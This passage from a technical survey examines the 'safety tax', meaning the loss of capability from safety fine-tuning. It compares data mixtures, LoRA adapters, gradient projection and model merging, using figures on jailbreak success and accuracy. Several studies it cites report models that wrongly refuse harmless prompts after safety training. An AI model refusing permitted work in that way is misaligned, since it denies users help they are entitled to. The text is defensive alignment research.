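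The training method may also affect how much look-alikes weaken safety. In Liu and colleagues' SFT experiment, adding word-matched look-alikes raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 15.2% to 24.0%. With reinforcement learning that rewarded both safe and helpful responses, no WildJailbreak attack succeeded with or without the look-alikes. Adding them reduced wrongful refusals from 74.3% to 28.7% and raised attack success on the other two safety tests by about 1 and 3 percentage points.

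The calculation also suggests that the danger is greatest when a frame appears only in look-alikes. Then $n = 0$ and the best value of $p$ is zero, so a model that responds only to the frame learns to answer every request in it. Each look-alike should therefore have a harmful counterpart in the same form. None of these teams tested an attacker who had studied the look-alikes and copied their wording, which would be the most direct test of the objection.

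## What safety data costs in capability, and whether to split it between models

Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics or programming even if the model still answers every harmless request. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax, and they disagree about whether it is avoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that fine-tuning on safety data "inevitably" causes. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the evidence justifies measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that usefulness has to fall.

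If the capability loss from safety training comes from how a developer combines or trains on the data, a better method could avoid most of it, but if the loss is inevitable, the developer can only decide how much to accept. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, describe one avoidable cause, which is that safety training changes weights that other abilities also depend on, so the model forgets some of what it could do. They add that poor data, badly calibrated refusals and training settings can also contribute.

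### Full training and low-rank adapters

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran SFT on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, updating every weight. They combined 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses with 4,000 to 20,000 general examples from OpenOrca, a public instruction set, so the safety share ranged from 50% down to 17%. With more general data, the models kept more of their ability but gained less safety. Of the three general datasets they tried, LIMA led to the largest gain in safety and the largest loss of ability, and OpenOrca led to the smallest loss.

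They then tried LoRA, whose added weights, called a low-rank adapter, act as a small correction to the unchanged original weights $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The rank $r$ limits the correction to $r$ independent directions, whereas full training can change the weights in any direction.

The table compares full training on the 4,000 safety examples, full training on those plus 12,000 general examples, and an adapter trained on the safety examples alone. All figures are percentages, and lower is better for WildJailbreak.

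| Model | Test | Before | Full, safety only | Full, with general data | Adapter, safety only |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | WildJailbreak attacks | 40.1 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 7.8 |
| | MMLU | 70.4 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| | MATH-500 | 71.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildJailbreak attacks | 18.3 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 0.5 |
| | MMLU | 54.5 | 9.3 | 63.4 | 53.5 |
| | MATH-500 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
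| Mistral 7B | WildJailbreak attacks | 56.7 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 7.2 |
| | MMLU | 56.8 | 6.3 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| | MATH-500 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.6 |

The adapter had the best balance of safety and capability. It protected all three models better than the mixture did, and Qwen and Llama lost less than 2% of their original score on every ability test, but Mistral lost about 6% on MMLU and 5% on MT-Bench.

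The drop in scores under full training overstates how much knowledge the models lost. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, yet Llama scored 9.3% and Mistral 6.3%. Mou and colleagues found that these models often refused harmless instructions. In a similar run with DPO, Llama's MMLU score fell to 11.8% while its MATH-500 score didn't change. Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones might therefore have recovered much of the missing MMLU score, but the comparison has no separate test of over-refusal.

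Qwen's mathematics results are harder to explain that way. Adding 12,000 general examples raised its score by only one point, to 61.4%, still almost ten points below its starting score. OpenOrca's answers, which other models wrote, may have caused some of the loss. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on OpenOrca alone, which would have tested this.

Adapters also suit repeated rounds of patching, since the developer doesn't have to rebalance the whole mixture each time. Mou and colleagues divided 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and added one group per round. After the third round, attacks on the adapted Llama succeeded 1.5% of the time, and its MMLU score had fallen from 54.5% to 53.7%. With full DPO training, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time and MMLU was 44.7%. The attacks came from a fixed set, so the experiment doesn't show how well the patches would work against an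 attacker who adapts to them.

### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Mou and colleagues believe that adapters preserve ability because they put safety into a separate subspace, a small set of directions in the weights that barely overlaps with the directions the model already uses. To test this, they compared the eight main directions of each weight matrix with the eight main directions of the change that training made to it. The highest similarity between the two sets was typically below 0.1 with adapters and generally above 0.4 with full training.

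The adapter's low figure is about what a random change would produce. Llama's internal state has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large have a typical similarity of $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. The largest of the several thousand values in such a comparison would be about 0.06 by chance. Full training's overlap of 0.4 is far above that, so the difference between the methods is real. Adapters for finance and programming also overlapped more with the model's main directions and reduced its ability more, which suggests that refusals are unusually easy to add.

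Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked in five Llama and Qwen models for a set of weight directions that affects only safety, and didn't find one. They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights, then fine-tuned the models further on mathematics or on harmful answers. Changes along those directions were unusually effective at improving mathematics in the first case and at increasing harm in the second. When they trained on a mixture containing 20% harmful data and removed the changes along those directions, both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell.

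These experiments concern later fine-tuning, so they don't contradict the finding that an adapter can add refusals with little loss of capability. They do undermine the explanation that safety is separate from everything else. Any separation might also be temporary. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even if fine-tuning on a new task initially moves the weights at right angles to the directions that safety depends on, the curvature of the loss gradually bends that movement towards them. A developer who adds a safety adapter and then fine-tunes the model again should therefore retest its safety.

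### The loss in reasoning models

Reasoning models have shown some of the largest losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained every weight of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples. One set, DirectRefusal, had a fixed line or two of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, from SafeChain, had long reasoning traces. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of GPQA science questions answered correctly, followed by the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer.

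| Model | Before | Short refusals | Long reasoning traces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 60.4 | 35.4 / 0.8 | 51.5 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 / 50.7 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 54.6 / 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 1.2 | 41.4 / 30.5 |

Fine-tuning s1.1 on 1,000 short refusals cut its average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. The Qwen model it was built from scored 40.8%, so the refusals more than erased the gain from reasoning training. Fine-tuning on long reasoning traces instead left its accuracy at 56.3%.

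The traces reduced capability less partly because they improved safety less. LIMO lost eight points on GPQA when trained on them and didn't become any safer. But s1.1 lost less accuracy for the same safety gain with the traces than with the short refusals. Its average accuracy fell by about 0.24 points for each one-point drop in harmful answers, compared with 0.52 for the refusals. Training on the traces took 47% longer, though.

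Later work suggests that who wrote the reasoning traces matters more than whether the examples include them. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on three safety datasets. Average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with DirectRefusal, 40.7% with STAR-1 and 21.1% with R1-ACT. STAR-1 and R1-ACT both contain reasoning about whether a request is harmful, yet R1-ACT lowered accuracy nearly as much as DirectRefusal's short refusals.

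Xie and colleagues then had the model being trained restate each reasoning trace and answer in its own words, keeping the original wherever the new version rambled or commented on the task. Training on the rewritten sets gave accuracies of 48.7%, 44.1% and 42.3%, and average safety stayed above 96%. When they fixed the total at 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Earlier results on prompt injection and political requests also found that training on a model's own answers did less damage. But even the best rewritten set left average accuracy nine points below the original model's.

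Larger sets of unmodified safety data reduced accuracy more. Training on ten examples raised the average share of safe responses from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, but ten weren't enough, because the models then answered only 30 to 52% of the harmless XSTest prompts, depending on the dataset, compared with 100% before training.

Adapters avoid much of the loss in reasoning models too. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025), adapters of rank 1 made three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as full training did, with accuracy close to the original. The paper's theory predicts that the loss of existing ability grows roughly as

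$$\text{loss} \propto \frac{\text{rank beyond what refusals need}}{\text{number of dimensions the ability is spread over}}$$

Refusing seems to need very few directions and reasoning probably uses many, so setting an adapter's rank slightly too high does little harm to reasoning. The theory also predicts more harm to simpler abilities, and adapters gave a poor trade-off between safety and capability on a 1.5-billion-parameter instruction model. But Mou and colleagues got good results on three larger instruction models, so the smaller model's poor result could be due to its size or the tests rather than its lack of reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested only direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks.

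An adapter that preserves a model's ability may have learned nothing from the safety data. When Xie and colleagues trained a compressed adapter on the original DirectRefusal data, reasoning accuracy stayed at 58.0%, but the model scored the same as the untrained model on all three tests of safe responses. The same kind of adapter trained on the rewritten data reached 98.7% safety and 59.2% accuracy.

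### Removing the conflict during training

A developer can also keep training every weight but block the changes that would reduce ability. In *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a reasoning model learns from safety, mathematics, programming and general-knowledge prompts at once, through reinforcement learning. Each step computes one gradient for safety, $g_s$, and one for reasoning, $g_r$. If they conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

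$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

For example, if $g_s = (3, -1)$ and $g_r = (0, 2)$, the two conflict in the second coordinate and the corrected gradient is $(3, 0)$. If they don't conflict, $g_s$ stays the same.

After safety training, the average score on five ability tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for a 14-billion-parameter one. When trained on STAR-1, a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset, the same models averaged 61.5% and 68.7%. Removing the gradient correction lowered the smaller model's MATH-500 score from 93.1% to 90.6%, and so did removing the general data.

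The averages understate the method's drawbacks. The larger model's gain depends on one extra correct answer in a 30-question mathematics contest. The smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The smaller model also seems to be the version trained without harmless look-alikes, since the safety scores match. That version refused 47.7% of harmless prompts, up from 4.7% before training. Adding look-alikes cut the rate to 22.3%, but the main results don't include capability scores for the version trained with them.

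Sun, Zhang and colleagues use a similar correction with SFT and DPO. They need only a small set of general examples to estimate which directions to protect, though they have to update the estimate during training.

### Mixing data or merging models

Another way to keep the objectives apart is to train one model for usefulness and another for safety, then combine their weights. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared this with the 15% safety mixture from their multilingual experiments. Both models started from Aya 23. The simplest merge is a weighted average,

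$$\theta = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{general}} + t\,\theta_{\text{safety}}$$

where $t$ is the weight of the safety model. SLERP follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. TIES drops small changes and keeps only those that agree in sign, and DARE-TIES first discards some changes at random.

Each cell below shows two percentages, the reduction in harmful responses and then the share of 200 ordinary prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the original model's.

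| Model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| General data only | 41.4 / 70.0 | 39.2 / 70.7 |
| 15% safety mixture | 56.6 / 67.4 | 54.7 / 71.0 |
| Safety data only | 64.4 / 64.8 | 68.2 / 75.0 |
| Linear merge | 49.1 / 76.0 | 48.6 / 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 58.2 / 72.6 | 57.8 / 78.0 |
| TIES merge | 45.2 / 74.9 | 65.1 / 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1 / 70.0 | 55.9 / 78.5 |

SLERP beat the mixture on both measures with both training methods, but merging wasn't reliably better. Three of the four SFT merges were less safe than the mixture, and with DPO, TIES scored ten points higher on safety but seven lower on preference. The comparison also favoured merging, because the researchers searched for the best blend but tested only one data ratio for the mixture.

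The DPO model trained on safety data alone is stronger evidence against a fixed loss of capability from safety training, because it beat the mixture on both measures. It was much safer than the SLERP merge and only three points less preferred. However, preferences on open-ended prompts are a poor measure of lost knowledge or mathematical skill, where Mou and colleagues found the largest drops.

A larger comparison generally favored merging, by a modest margin. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, tested 12 merging methods and 3 ways of mixing data on two model families, with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the objectives. Their new merging method did best, beating data mixing by 2 to 5% and earlier merging methods by 1 to 3%. They also found that noise from the preference data built up as they merged more models.

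### One mixture, one merged model or two models

A developer can also leave the models separate and run them in sequence, as the Virginia Tech team did with its refusal and secure-coding models. The three approaches have different costs:

| Approach | Cost | Main ways to fail | What the data must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mixture | A training run for each ratio tried; one model to run | A bad ratio loses safety or ability, and each new patch can upset the balance | Safety and general data in suitable proportions |
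| Merged weights | A training run for each objective, then cheap trials of different blends; one model to run | Changes from the two models cancel out, or the merge favours one objective | A good dataset for each objective, and a shared starting model |
| Models in sequence | A training run for each model; more memory and a delay on every request | Wrongful refusals add up, and each model may miss what the other was meant to catch | Look-alikes for the refusal model; secure and general examples for the model that answers |

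If two models in sequence each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they refuse $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$. Under the same assumption, if each model alone would comply with 10% of malicious requests, only 1% get past both. Real models trained on overlapping data will tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects should be smaller.

Running models in sequence doesn't always preserve capability either, as the Virginia Tech system's lower HumanEval score showed. If both models train on the same full dataset, as they did in that system, the developer still has to choose the proportions of data in it.

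An adapter is a reasonable first choice for a developer who has plenty of red-team failures but no general data that suits the model. It needs one training run and no second model, and the developer can remove it if it causes problems. Merging makes more sense when separate teams have already trained models from the same starting point. A sequence is easiest to justify when the two jobs need different responses, such as declining to write malware and writing secure code. None of these studies compares all three approaches on the same model and data, so a developer would need a test like ReSI's, which rejects any candidate that gains safety by giving up too much usefulness.
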